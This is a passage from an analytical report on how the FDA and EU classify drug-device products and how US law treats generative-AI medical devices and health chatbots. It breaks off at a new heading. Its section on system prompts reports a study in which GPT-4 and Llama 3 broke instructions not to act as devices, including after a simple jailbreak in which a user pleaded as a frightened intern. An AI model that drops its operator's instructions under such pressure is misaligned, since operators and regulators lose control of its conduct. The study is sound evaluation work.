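The barium drink Vanilla SilQ is a contrast agent, a substance that makes tissues easier to see in medical scans. It coats the digestive tract and absorbs X-rays, so the tract shows up clearly in the image. Some contrast agents act chemically in the body, but the FDA conceded that this one appeared to meet the legal definition of a device.

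The FDA classified it as a drug anyway. The agency had long regulated all contrast agents as drugs for consistency, because all of them met the broad definition of a drug and only some met the definition of a device. It argued that it could choose how to classify a product that met both definitions, and cited the 1990 law on combination products, which had deleted the words that excluded devices from the definition of a drug.

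The D.C. Circuit disagreed in April 2021. Because every device also meets the definition of a drug, the FDA's argument would have let the agency move any device, however safe, into the more demanding regime. The court read the 1990 deletion more narrowly, as a change that allowed the review of drug-device combinations. It held that the FDA must regulate a device as a device unless it is part of such a combination. Judge Cornelia Pillard agreed that the FDA had misread the law but thought her colleagues had gone too far in removing all overlap between the two definitions.

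The court did not decide whether Vanilla SilQ was a device. It remarked that a drink does not obviously belong in a statutory list of instruments, machines, implants and "similar or related" articles. The FDA had never examined that question because it did not have to under its own theory.

The ruling affected products well beyond barium. *After court defeat, FDA shifts to regulating some drugs as devices* (Craven, 2021) reported in August 2021 that the agency was preparing to move some products it had approved as drugs. In December 2022, Congress amended section 503 to classify contrast agents, radioactive drugs and certain nonprescription drugs as drugs, not devices. The amendment ended Genus's victory on contrast agents after about 20 months, but the court's general rule still applies to products the amendment does not cover.

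Both lawsuits were about how to classify a product or its parts, which must be settled before the primary mode of action can be used to choose a lead centre. Genus's drink was not a combination product at all, and Prevor had dropped its alternative argument that its wash was a combination product led by its device part. Both courts ruled against the FDA even though they applied a doctrine that favoured an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in 2024, so the agency would probably have less room to interpret the statute today.

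### The Cures Act and the complaint of bias

Device companies have long suspected the FDA of using any chemical effect as a reason to call a product a drug. Congress responded in December 2016 with section 3038 of the 21st Century Cures Act, which bars the FDA from finding that a combination product's primary mode of action is that of a drug or biologic "solely because" the product has some chemical action in or on the body.

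Under the section, a company that disagrees with the FDA's finding can also demand a written rationale that refers to the scientific evidence. It can then propose studies of how much the chemical action matters, and the two sides have up to 90 days to agree on a design. If the company carries out the agreed study, the FDA must consider the results, but its original decision stands in the meantime.

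These provisions would probably not have saved Prevor, because they govern the choice of a primary mode of action and Prevor lost on whether its liquid met the definition of a device. By 2015, the FDA had also concluded that chemical action was essential to how the liquid worked, and was no longer relying on the mere presence of that action.

Complaints have continued. Medtech Insight's *Combination Product Designations At US FDA Need Faster Appeals, Petition Says* describes a petition on behalf of an unnamed company whose appeal had been pending for 18 months. The petition asks for deadlines on appeals and objects to the FDA's delays in answering companies that dispute a finding that their product has a drug or biological mode of action. Some companies told Eastern Research Group that they could not find out who had reviewed their informal requests, and wondered whether the right experts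 had given enough weight to favourable studies.

The FDA's figures lean towards drugs. In its informal advice on combination products in fiscal year 2024, the FDA named the drug centre 21 times, the device centre six times and the biologics centre once. None of its six formal decisions on single products classified the product as a device. But about half of that year's new applications were for delivery devices filled with a drug or biologic, such as injector pens. The contents of those products usually provide the treatment, so even a neutral office would send few of them to the device centre.

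In the Prevor dispute, the FDA defended its decision with evidence about the particular product, much of it from Prevor's own promotional material and published studies, which credited the wash's success to its chemistry. The agency also argued that it must often classify products before anyone has measured exactly how they work. This is a real difficulty, but Collyer did not accept it as an excuse for departing from the statute.

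Outsiders can't easily tell whether the FDA was biased toward classifying products as drugs or the products really were drugs. They would need to see what companies had asked for and how the FDA had treated similar products, but the FDA told the court that it generally cannot release its classification decisions because they contain trade secrets.

### One lead centre, two sets of rules

A prefilled syringe has one lead centre, but its maker still has to satisfy both drug and device law. For years the FDA had no general rule on how to combine the two sets of manufacturing requirements. Only the device rules required "design controls", a documented process for planning, testing and changing a design. The drug rules required makers to test how long a product remains stable and to print an expiry date. A factory that followed only its lead centre's usual rules could miss something important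 about the other component.

Under a 2013 FDA rule, a company that makes a combination product as a single item or package can comply with both sets of manufacturing requirements in full, or follow one set and add specified parts of the other. A syringe maker whose factory follows the drug requirements, for example, adds design controls and the device rules on buying components and correcting faults. This approach avoids two largely duplicate quality systems while keeping the requirements specific to each component.

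After Genus, the rule unexpectedly applied to some ordinary eye drops. The FDA had treated a dropper packaged with eye medicine as part of the drug. Once the court required the FDA to regulate devices as devices, the agency decided the dropper was a device, which made the package a combination product.

A second rule, published in December 2016, covers reports of harm after sale. A company with one approved application for the whole product mainly follows the reporting rules for that type of application but must also file certain reports for the other component. For example, the maker of a syringe approved as a drug must also report device malfunctions that could cause serious injury if they happened again. If different companies hold the applications for the separate parts, each must send the other any reports of deaths, serious injuries and other adverse events within five days.

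That last duty addresses a problem much like the one with the four AI products described earlier, where each company sees only part of a pattern. However, it binds only companies that hold an FDA application for their component, and a supplier of a general-purpose model normally would not hold one.

The FDA's report for 2024 shows that this work continues. The Office of Combination Products helped with 38 questions about particular products already on the market, including who must report harm and how inspectors should apply the manufacturing rules. It was also still trying to clarify the status of software used with a drug or biologic.

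### A similar test in Europe, with no agency in charge

The European Union classifies drug-device products in much the same way. Its Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires authorities to pay particular attention to a product's "principal mode of action" when deciding whether it is a medicine or a device. As in the United States, a stent whose drug coating only assists the scaffold is classed as a device, and a disposable syringe sold prefilled with a medicine is classed as a medicine.

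No European agency has the FDA's authority over both drugs and devices. The stent's maker chooses a notified body, an independent organisation that national authorities have approved to assess devices. The notified body must ask a national medicines agency or the European Medicines Agency for a scientific opinion on the drug, and the agency has up to 210 days to reply. For the syringe, a medicines authority approves the product, and the maker's application must include evidence that the device part meets device requirements, usually an opinion or certificate from a notified body.

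This consultation is stronger than the FDA's in one respect. A notified body may not certify the stent if the medicines authority's opinion is unfavourable, whereas an FDA centre that only advises the lead has no veto. The EU system has a weakness when authorities disagree about what a product is. The French company Laboratoires Lyocentre was selling capsules of live bacteria in Finland as a device when the Finnish regulator decided that they were a medicine. In 2013 the EU's Court of Justice held that one country could reach that conclusion even though others treated the same capsules as a device. The European Commission can now settle a classification for the whole EU at a member country's request, but a company has no equivalent of the FDA's 60-day procedure.

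The test can sort ordinary products without one agency in charge, since Europe has no such agency and reaches the same answers on stents and syringes. Having one agency matters more when the answer is disputed. The FDA can give one decision for the whole country by a fixed date, and can later move the product to another centre. It could also write the 2013 and 2016 rules itself because it administers both drug and device requirements. In Europe, legislators had to write the connections between authorities into the law. For instance, if a serious incident with a coated stent may involve the drug, the device authority must by law inform the medicines authority that gave the opinion.

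Having one agency in charge has not made consultation punctual. The FDA's centres have shared a commissioner throughout, but the device centre still missed most of the dates in Eastern Research Group's sample. The comparison with Europe is limited because Europe has many national authorities, as well as notified bodies that manufacturers choose and pay, and it publishes no matching figures on delay. Even so, separate regulators of medical devices, banks and toys could probably agree on a sorting test among themselves, but they would need a law giving someone authority over all of them to get binding deadlines and joint rules.

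## A general-purpose model inside a US medical device

The FDA's device centre would review all of the hospital triage device described earlier, because the device contains no drug or biological product. But the FDA deals with the integrator, and the model that generates the replies to patients belongs to another company. US device law normally treats that company as a supplier.

### The finished device and its parts

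Whether software is a medical device in the United States depends on its intended use. A company that sells a triage product has given its software a medical purpose, but a provider that offers a model for whatever its customers want to do has not. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from a consultancy that guides device makers through FDA review, quotes the agency as saying that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices."

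The triage company is responsible for everything in its product, including the parts it buys. The legal definition of a device covers components, and under the FDA's quality rules, software can be a component. But the FDA exempts companies that make only components from those rules, though it encourages them to comply.

The FDA has long treated third-party software this way. Its guidance on off-the-shelf software, which dates from 1999, covers generally available programs whose development the device maker does not control, such as operating systems. The maker has to identify the program and its version, explain what it does in the device, work out what would happen if it failed, and test it there. A language model fits this description, but awkwardly, because the triage company has no copy of the model and so cannot keep an old version in its device for years, as a manufacturer can with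 an operating system.

Since February 2026, device makers have worked under the Quality Management System Regulation, which takes most of its requirements from the international standard ISO 13485. The standard requires a device maker to choose suppliers by set criteria, in proportion to the risk of the purchased item, and to keep checking their performance. Where applicable, the maker must have a written agreement that the supplier will notify it of relevant changes before making them. When the maker learns of a change, it must determine whether the change affects the device.

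All these duties fall on the buyer. If the triage company never asked how the provider handles updates, an FDA inspector could fault the company but could not make the provider offer better terms. A large device manufacturer may be able to negotiate such terms, but a start-up will more likely have to accept the standard contract, as Belo presumably did before Anthropic cut off its access.

Focusing on the finished device makes good technical sense. The law firm WSGR points out that prompts, retrieved documents, guardrails, workflow and the user interface can all affect how a device performs, so benchmark results for the model alone are unlikely to show that the device performs competently.

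The FDA has little experience with such products. MedTech Dive reported, citing a spokesperson for the FDA's parent department, that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Innolitics describes an apparent exception, a product from the company UpDoc that the FDA cleared in December 2025. In it, a language model talks to patients under a clinician's supervision. Perhaps the department doesn't count it because a fixed protocol underlies the conversation.

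### The discussion paper of August 2026

On August 18, 2026, the FDA's device centre published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page paper with 26 questions for the public. According to the agency's page for the paper, it is neither draft nor final guidance, changes no policy, and does not set out the evidence that future applications will need. The paper also leaves open whether the FDA already has the legal authority to do what it describes. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) thinks that the paper's ideas about development and premarket review fit existing processes, but that those about monitoring after sale may need new powers.

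Formal policy could be years away. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA issued a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance documents years later.

The paper starts by judging risk on two axes. The first is how independently the software acts, from giving information, to directing someone to act, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The second is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics repeats several of the FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy carries little risk. Telling a patient with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department carries a lot, even though the software only produces words. Among software that acts alone, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat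 would carry less risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

The triage device directs action because nurses would see patients in roughly the order it suggests. A mistake could be fatal. The risk would be higher if the hospital let the device set the order without a nurse's approval. A disclaimer would not necessarily lower the risk. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) reports the FDA's point that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make an output less directive. The agency is also considering errors in both directions. If the device marked every patient as urgent, it would never miss an emergency, but the sickest patients would wait longer.

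Covington notes that the framework does not settle whether a given function is a device at all, how a position on the axes relates to the FDA's three existing device classes, or how much evidence each position requires. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that if a small difference in how a company describes its device produces a large difference in regulatory burden, companies may design around the boundary instead of reducing the risk. The triage company could try this kind of regulatory arbitrage by presenting its ranking as background information for the nurse. The FDA's answer is to treat directiveness as a continuum and look at what the output does, which makes arbitrage harder but also makes it harder for an honest company to predict where on the continuum its product will fall.

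### An exam, then supervised practice

Regulators usually test software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs. The FDA acknowledges that the range may be too large for this to be practical with generative AI (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). The agency is therefore considering an approach loosely based on how doctors qualify. The device would first undergo benchmarking, which is like an exam, and then be tested under clinical conditions. In both stages the FDA would assess the device "as configured and intended to be deployed for real-world use", not the model alone.

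Benchmarking means running large numbers of reusable tests without patients. Innolitics lists ten elements from the paper, covering safety, clinical proficiency, performance across different conditions and patient groups, and the behaviour of devices that carry out several steps by themselves. A tester of the triage device would check whether it recognises an emergency as the conversation unfolds and asks the necessary questions before reaching a conclusion. They would also repeat the same case many times, reword it and make the conversation longer. After the bad update in the running example, the device skips a required question about breathing when conversations are long, so these tests could catch the fault.

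The device maker would set the passing scores in advance. The experts who score the answers should be independent of both the device maker and the model's developer, and the FDA would expect the same if a language model did the scoring.

Clinical confirmation could take any of five forms. The maker could run the device on real patients' records, test it with trained actors as patients, have clinicians judge its answers in real cases, or run a prospective clinical study, which the FDA does not expect for every device. It could also install the device in a working hospital but hide its output from staff, which the FDA calls shadow deployment. This would suit the triage device well. For a few weeks, the device could question and rank arriving patients while nurses ranked them as usual, and the company could then compare the two rankings without putting anyone at risk.

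Lenz regards benchmarking and clinical confirmation as essentially the verification and validation that device makers already do. She thinks the paper skips the earlier question of how a company should write design requirements for a product whose answers vary. The pass marks for the tests are supposed to come from those requirements. The Chamber objects to the word "competency" because it suggests a general, human-like ability, and wants tests of the particular tasks a device will perform. The two approaches would probably be much the same for a triage device. They would differ more for a device meant to discuss any medical question, because nobody could list all its tasks.

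### Less certainty before sale, more checking afterwards

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks at authorisation if the maker monitored the device more closely afterwards. WSGR describes three kinds of monitoring in the paper. The maker could rerun the benchmarks on a schedule and whenever the underlying model changed. Independent clinicians could review samples of real conversations. The maker could also check for drift, a decline in performance as the patients, the data or parts of the model change.

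Innolitics strongly favours the trade. It argues that a study before sale tests one version of a model on one group of patients, months before launch, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics isn't neutral, since its clients would save money, but its argument is good for devices built on someone else's model, because even a careful study of last year's version may be of little use in judging the version in use today.

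Monitoring detects some faults only after they reach patients. In triage, the first sign of a fault might be a missed emergency. Monitoring also helps less if the model's provider has already replaced the old version, because the triage company cannot restore it.

The FDA might not go through with the trade. Lenz says earlier FDA guidance suggested that data collected after sale could make up for some uncertainty about effectiveness, but in her firm's experience the device centre has been reluctant to accept this in practice. She also explains that under the current quality rules, new verification after release is triggered by a design change. A model's performance can drift without any distinct change, so routine retesting might require new rules. The agency is nonetheless trying something similar in a small pilot programme called TEMPO, which, according to MedTech Dive, lets participating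 companies collect real-world data without first obtaining premarket authorisation. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone through an AI voice agent.

### The triage device after an update

Suppose the provider releases the bad update after the FDA has cleared the triage device. If the old version keeps running, the triage company can test the update before switching to it, but if the provider updates the model under the same name, the change reaches the device immediately.

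The fault may well go unnoticed. The provider knows that it changed the model but probably knows nothing about the breathing question. The FDA has no application from the provider and receives no notice from it. A nurse might see one odd ranking and attribute it to chance. The triage company will find the fault only if it keeps testing a product that it hasn't changed. In 2024 Innolitics proposed repeating a performance test every night to catch unannounced changes by a cloud supplier. The FDA's paper now asks how device makers should detect and respond to such changes, and Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible ways to do so.

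The tests have to be fairly large. Suppose the new version skips the breathing question in 1% of long conversations. If the test conversations are independent, a test of 50 would miss the fault about 60% of the time (0.99^50). The company would need about 300 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing even one failure. Running that many is practical for software, but it tests only one question in one kind of conversation.

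Once the company knows about the update, it has to retest the device and decide whether to go back to the FDA. Under current rules, the maker of a device cleared by the equivalence route needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A new model in a triage device could easily do so. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is considering approaches for generative devices that range from only documenting the change in the company's own quality system to getting FDA authorisation before making it.

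If the FDA accepts a predetermined change control plan, the company can later make the changes described in it without a new application. The company includes the plan in its original application, along with the tests it will run and its assessment of the risks. The first such plans appeared in 2020, and Congress gave the FDA explicit authority for them in December 2022.

For the triage device, a plan might allow the company to move to a newer version of the same model if that version passes all the original benchmarks, including 300 long conversations about breathing. Hall Render sees a tension here, because these plans cover changes that a company can specify in advance, and generative AI may change in ways that nobody can predict well enough to specify. The triage company doesn't know what the provider will change next, so it can describe the test a new model must pass but not the model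 itself. The FDA's paper suggests that plans may help with certain changes, but it doesn't settle whether a good test can replace a description of the new model.

| Change | How the triage company learns of it | Could a plan cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| The company rewrites its own system prompt | It makes the change itself | Yes, if the plan describes that kind of edit and how to test it |
| The provider offers a new version and keeps the old one | From the provider's announcement | Perhaps, if the FDA accepts a plan based mainly on tests |
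| The provider changes the model behind the same name | Possibly only from its own repeated tests | Hardly, because the change reaches patients before anyone tests it |
| The provider retires the old version | From the retirement notice | Only if a replacement passes the planned tests in time |

The company is under the most pressure when its model is retired. The FDA aims to decide an ordinary equivalence application within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company's answers. If Anthropic gave only its minimum 60 days' notice and the triage company had no plan, the company could run out of time even if it filed on the first day, before testing anything. OpenAI's usual six months' notice would leave it about three months to test the replacement and prepare the application.

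If the replacement fails the tests, more time for paperwork won't help. The company would have to find another model, build its own safeguards around this one or withdraw the device. It could also have designed the product differently from the start. In a product like UpDoc's, with a fixed protocol behind the conversation, ordinary software could track the required questions and withhold the ranking until the patient had answered them all. Another option is a model with openly available weights, which the company can run on its own computers for as long as it likes. No provider can then change or retire the model without warning, but the company has to maintain it alone.

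### A confidential file about the model

The triage company cannot tell the FDA much about how the provider trained or tested the model. To give the FDA this information, the paper proposes a Foundation Model Device Master File, which would extend the FDA's existing master file programme for devices. A model's developer or a platform provider, such as a cloud company that offers other companies' models, could file one. Filing would be voluntary.

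According to Hall Render, the file might cover the model's architecture, the sources of its training data, the uses it supports, and its known limitations and failures. It might also include results on healthcare benchmarks and for different patient groups, a description of the safety guardrails, commitments about updates, and information on whether audit logs are available.

As with other master files, the triage company could, with the provider's permission, cite the file in its application without seeing its contents. FDA reviewers would read the file alongside the company's own tests.

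Suppose the file records that the model tends to lose track of standing instructions as a conversation grows longer. An FDA reviewer who knew this could ask the triage company for tests with longer conversations, but could not share the provider's confidential results to explain why. This is better for patients than nobody at the FDA knowing. Still, it is odd that the company, which must keep the device safe every day, would have less information about this weakness than the agency that reviews the device occasionally.

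The file might also contain less than this. Innolitics describes it as a way to submit information from model cards or system cards, the documents in which developers summarise a model's abilities, tests and risks. Many developers already publish these, and a file that only repeated the public version would save some copying but would give the FDA almost no new information.

Filing would not mean the FDA had approved the model for any medical use. The FDA judges whether a device is safe and effective for its intended use, and a general-purpose model has no particular medical use to judge it against. The same model could work well in a triage device that asks a limited set of questions and badly in one that allows open-ended conversation. The triage company would still have to show that its own device works with its prompts, users and setting.

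The main benefit would be less duplication. If twenty device makers use one model, the FDA could collect the information about it once, and WSGR points out that each maker would no longer have to reproduce information it may not possess. This would partly address a complaint from the 2005 rulemaking that when several drug makers share a delivery device, their reviewers might make conflicting demands. Every reviewer would start from the same facts, although each could still draw a different conclusion. The file would belong to the FDA's programme, and the proposal does not provide for sharing it with the regulators of the loan assistant or the talking bear.

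### What drug ingredients have that models lack

Drug makers have relied on master files for decades. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, gave MedTech Dive the example of a gel capsule maker that may want to keep its ingredients and process secret from the drug company buying the capsules. Suppliers of active ingredients use the same system. The FDA does not approve or disapprove a drug master file, but it reviews the contents when an application refers to them. If reviewers find a deficiency, they discuss the details with the supplier and tell the applicant that there is a problem.

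This works partly because of rules that would not apply to the proposed model files. Under the drug regulations, a supplier must tell every company authorised to cite its file before changing the information in it, so that those companies can amend their applications. In the August paper, a provider could choose whether to include a commitment to announce updates. US law also counts an ingredient of a drug as a drug, and the FDA inspects factories that make active ingredients. The agency has no comparable routine for inspecting companies that train language models.

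General-purpose model providers also have less commercial reason than suppliers of active drug ingredients to document their products for the FDA. An ingredient supplier that refused would have trouble selling to drug makers, its main customers. A model provider sells to every kind of business and could lose all its device-maker customers with little effect on its overall sales.

The FDA recognises this difficulty. According to Innolitics, the agency acknowledged that model developers have "limited incentive to disclose" when it asked what would make voluntary files useful. Innolitics thinks a file could become a selling point, because customers would get their products through review more easily. One file could also spare a provider from answering the same questions for each device maker.

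However, a provider that releases several models a year would have to keep updating its files, and a promise to announce changes could delay an urgent fix. Providers may also have a legal concern. As described earlier, American product law generally protects the supplier of a sound component unless the supplier takes a substantial part in integrating it into the product. A file listing supported healthcare uses would not by itself count as substantial participation, but a cautious lawyer might not want to create a document showing that the provider knew how hospitals would use its model.

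The providers most likely to file voluntarily are therefore those that already want healthcare business, such as OpenAI, which offers healthcare configurations. A provider that isn't seeking healthcare business has little reason to file, even if device makers use its models, and those may be the models the FDA knows least about. The agency could strengthen the incentive by reviewing device applications faster when they cite a good file, or by asking for more tests when they cite none. Device makers would then have a reason to prefer suppliers that file.

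### Who should answer for the model

*GenAI*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, counted more than 500 comments on the paper and found that the advice varied widely. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reported that groups representing healthcare providers asked the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, because they said the companies that make the tools are best able to evaluate them.

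The Chamber of Commerce drew its comments from model providers, device makers and health systems. It supported the two-axis framework as a way to think about risk, but not as a new classification system, and asked for objective criteria with worked examples. It also objected to treating a function as riskier simply because a patient uses it, and wanted the FDA to consider whether someone qualified checks the output before it affects care. Because the Chamber represents both model providers and the device makers they supply, its letter is poor evidence of what either side would accept from the other in a supply contract.

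Device makers have generally wanted the FDA to keep to its existing powers and rules. In January 2025, the industry group AdvaMed took that position on generative AI, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its review pathways (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*). When the FDA later asked how to monitor AI devices in use, MedTech Dive reported that device companies opposed new requirements, patients wanted stronger reporting, and medical groups insisted that manufacturers were responsible for reporting.

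Individual companies sounded more relaxed about the August paper. The chief executive of Aidoc, which is developing generative software to read chest X-rays, told MedTech Dive that specific guidance would be helpful but not critical, and UpDoc's chief executive praised the paper. But Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, said many other companies were staying with administrative tools and other uses outside FDA review until the agency clarified its expectations.

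Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told the same publication that vendors should make sure their products keep working, but that in her experience they did not always do so. Like the clinicians' groups, she was concerned with the division of work between the company that sells a tool and the hospital that uses it, neither of which is the provider of the model inside the tool.

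## Chatbots that give medical answers without being sold as medical devices

The consumer chatbot in the running example may use the same model as the hospital triage device, and the two could give identical answers to someone who describes chest pain. The triage company needs the FDA's permission to sell its product, but the chatbot company probably doesn't, because it has never offered its chatbot for a medical purpose.

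### Intended use as the boundary

Under US law, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease. The definition doesn't depend on what the software tells people or how much harm a mistake could do. Risk affects how strictly the FDA regulates a product only if the product meets this definition.

The FDA looks at each function of a product separately. *FDA Oversight* (Sandalow, Adams and Loud, 2025), a brief for the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, gives the example of software that transcribes a doctor's notes. Transcription alone would probably fall outside the FDA's rules, but if the same software also suggested diagnoses, that function could count as a medical device.

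A company can't settle whether its chatbot is a medical device just by denying a medical purpose. *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), an essay from the Petrie-Flom health law centre at Harvard, explains that the FDA may look beyond advertising to how the company designed the product, how it distributes it, and what it knows about how customers use it.

If a model writes, "This could be sepsis. Go to an emergency department now," how the law treats that advice depends on the product in which it appears.

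| Product containing the model | What the maker offers it for | Likely position under US device law |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital triage device | Ranking patients by urgency | Device |
| Reference tool for doctors | Suggesting diagnoses, with the evidence for each | Possibly excluded, though the urgency counts against it |
| Sleep and fitness app | Healthy living | Excluded for lifestyle advice, but not for this answer |
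| General chatbot | Answering questions on any subject | In practice, the FDA leaves it alone |

### Two exclusions, and what changed in January 2026

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed several kinds of software from the definition of a device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) lists them, including administrative software and electronic patient records. The two most relevant to chatbots are clinical decision support, which helps health professionals make decisions, and software that encourages a healthy lifestyle.

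Decision support escapes device regulation only if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns from devices such as heart monitors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
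4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations.

This exclusion doesn't cover a chatbot for patients, because the chatbot doesn't advise a professional. The triage device would also have difficulty qualifying, because nurses in an emergency department would see its rankings but might have little time to examine the reasons for them.

On January 6, 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on both exclusions without first asking for public comment. The National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), an article by lawyers at Polsinelli, explains the changes. The 2022 guidance treated software as a device if it gave a doctor one specific recommendation instead of several options. The agency still holds that view, but it no longer intends to enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets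 the other conditions. For example, a program could recommend a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The guidance does not explain how the FDA will decide whether only one option is appropriate.

The 2022 guidance also automatically treated software for time-critical decisions as a device. The FDA has now removed most of that language, but it will still consider urgency and the degree of automation when judging whether a professional can really review a recommendation. It has also become more flexible about how makers explain their software, and may accept a description of the general approach. This helps companies that use language models, because they cannot set out the model's reasoning as fixed rules.

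The antibiotic program is still legally a device. The FDA has only said that it won't enforce the rules against the program, and it could change that policy without Congress. A company that relies on the statutory exclusion is safer.

The wellness guidance covers low-risk products that encourage general health, or that help people reduce the risk or effects of certain chronic diseases through healthy living. Until January, the FDA considered any estimate of blood pressure to be inherently medical. It may now accept a wristband that estimates blood pressure, blood glucose or oxygen saturation as a wellness product, if the sensor is non-invasive and the maker offers the readings only for wellness. The product may also suggest seeing a professional about an unusual reading. However, it no longer qualifies if it refers to a specific disease, claims clinical accuracy or recommends a particular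 clinical action.

That condition is hard for a chatbot to meet because its users choose the subject. A company may advertise only sleep advice, but a customer can still ask whether a lump is cancer. A general-purpose model will usually answer unless the company finds a reliable way to stop it.

### Telling a model not to act like a device

The obvious way to keep a chatbot within the legal limits is to state them in its system prompt. *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2024) tested this with the May 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3. The prompt described each model as a decision support tool in a doctor's office that the FDA had not authorised as a device. It allowed the model to support a professional's judgment but not to replace or direct it, and warned against giving a specific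 diagnosis or treatment, especially in a severe, time-critical illness.

The researchers wrote scenarios for five specialties. In each, they first asked about preventive care, then described an emergency (cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis, stroke or opioid overdose). Finally, they tried a simple jailbreak (a message meant to get around a model's restrictions) in which the user pleaded for help as an intern who didn't know what to do. They ran each sequence five times, giving 25 answers per model at each stage.

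Both models followed the rules on preventive care, although Llama 3 sometimes began a forbidden answer and then replaced it with a refusal. In the emergencies, GPT-4 gave device-like advice every time and Llama 3 did so 52% of the time. After the intern's plea, GPT-4 gave such advice 80% of the time and Llama 3 did so 36% of the time. Weissman told Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, that the models broke the rules even when the prompt included one or more examples of acceptable answers. The journal *npj Digital Medicine* published the study in March 2025.

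These answers did not make GPT-4 a medical device, since the legal test is what a product is for. But an integrator that wants the decision support exclusion has to design its product to qualify, and the experiment suggests that a system prompt alone won't be enough. The researchers applied the FDA's 2022 guidance. Under the January 2026 policy, the agency might overlook some single recommendations, such as naloxone for an opioid overdose, though the urgency would still count against them.

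Following the instructions exactly would not have been a good result either. Much of the forbidden advice was what any bystander should do, such as calling an ambulance or starting CPR, and the model would have withheld it from the frightened intern.

Both models are now badly out of date, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on newer ones with the same instructions. The nearest later evidence comes from models that had no such instructions. For *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (2026), Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues put 227 questions from real patients to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek in July 2025. In 97% of the 908 answers, the model indicated that the patient should consult a professional, generally more firmly when the case was more urgent. Explicit warnings about the model's limits seem to have become much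 rarer. EMARKETER reported on research that found such warnings in 26% of medical answers in 2022 and 1% in 2025, not counting advice to see a doctor.

The two findings are compatible because newer models give fewer disclaimers, such as "I am not a doctor", but still routinely make judgments about urgency, such as "go to hospital now". The triage device is sold to make the same kind of judgment.

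### ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 for a small group of users and opened it to users across the United States in July. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes a separate space in ChatGPT where people can connect their medical records, Apple Health data and wellness apps. The company reported that more than 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about health and wellness.

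In the announcement, OpenAI says the product is designed to "support, not replace, medical care" and is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". The company suggests using it to understand test results, prepare for appointments, plan meals and exercise, and compare insurance. Information Age's *Would you trust ChatGPT with your medical data* noted that the marketing also showed users asking how to relieve symptoms.

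OpenAI also wrote that more than 260 physicians had helped shape the product's responses, including "how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician". That makes the disclaimer harder to accept at face value, because advice on how soon to see a doctor is a form of triage, and OpenAI worked on it deliberately.

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health on 60 short patient cases, varying details such as race and sex to collect 960 answers. In each case it had to choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and going to an emergency department. It chose too low a level of care in 52% of the emergencies, but in none of a separate set of textbook emergencies that included stroke and anaphylaxis.

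The product encourages people to connect medical data such as test results, but this data had mixed effects on its answers. Adding test results and examination findings raised overall accuracy from 55% to 78%. But when a patient reported thoughts of taking a lot of pills, a banner offering crisis help appeared in all 16 answers without laboratory results and in none of the 16 with normal results.

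The 52% figure is weaker than it looks. It comes from 64 answers to four cases, all about either asthma or a complication of diabetes. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) ran the basic versions of the same cases on six newer general models, but not on ChatGPT Health. With the original wording, the models underrated the urgency in 17% of their answers to emergency cases. The rate rose to 50% when they replied to a patient-style message in their own words, but every answer scored as a failure advised seeking care the same day, which the scoring treated as the 24-to-48-hour category. In a related test of an asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 answers when it had to pick a letter, and in all 25 when it could write freely.

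Nobody has a reliable figure for how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies. That uncertainty matters a great deal for patients but less for the question of intended use, because the chatbots in both studies answered when asked how soon a patient needed care.

### Who could act

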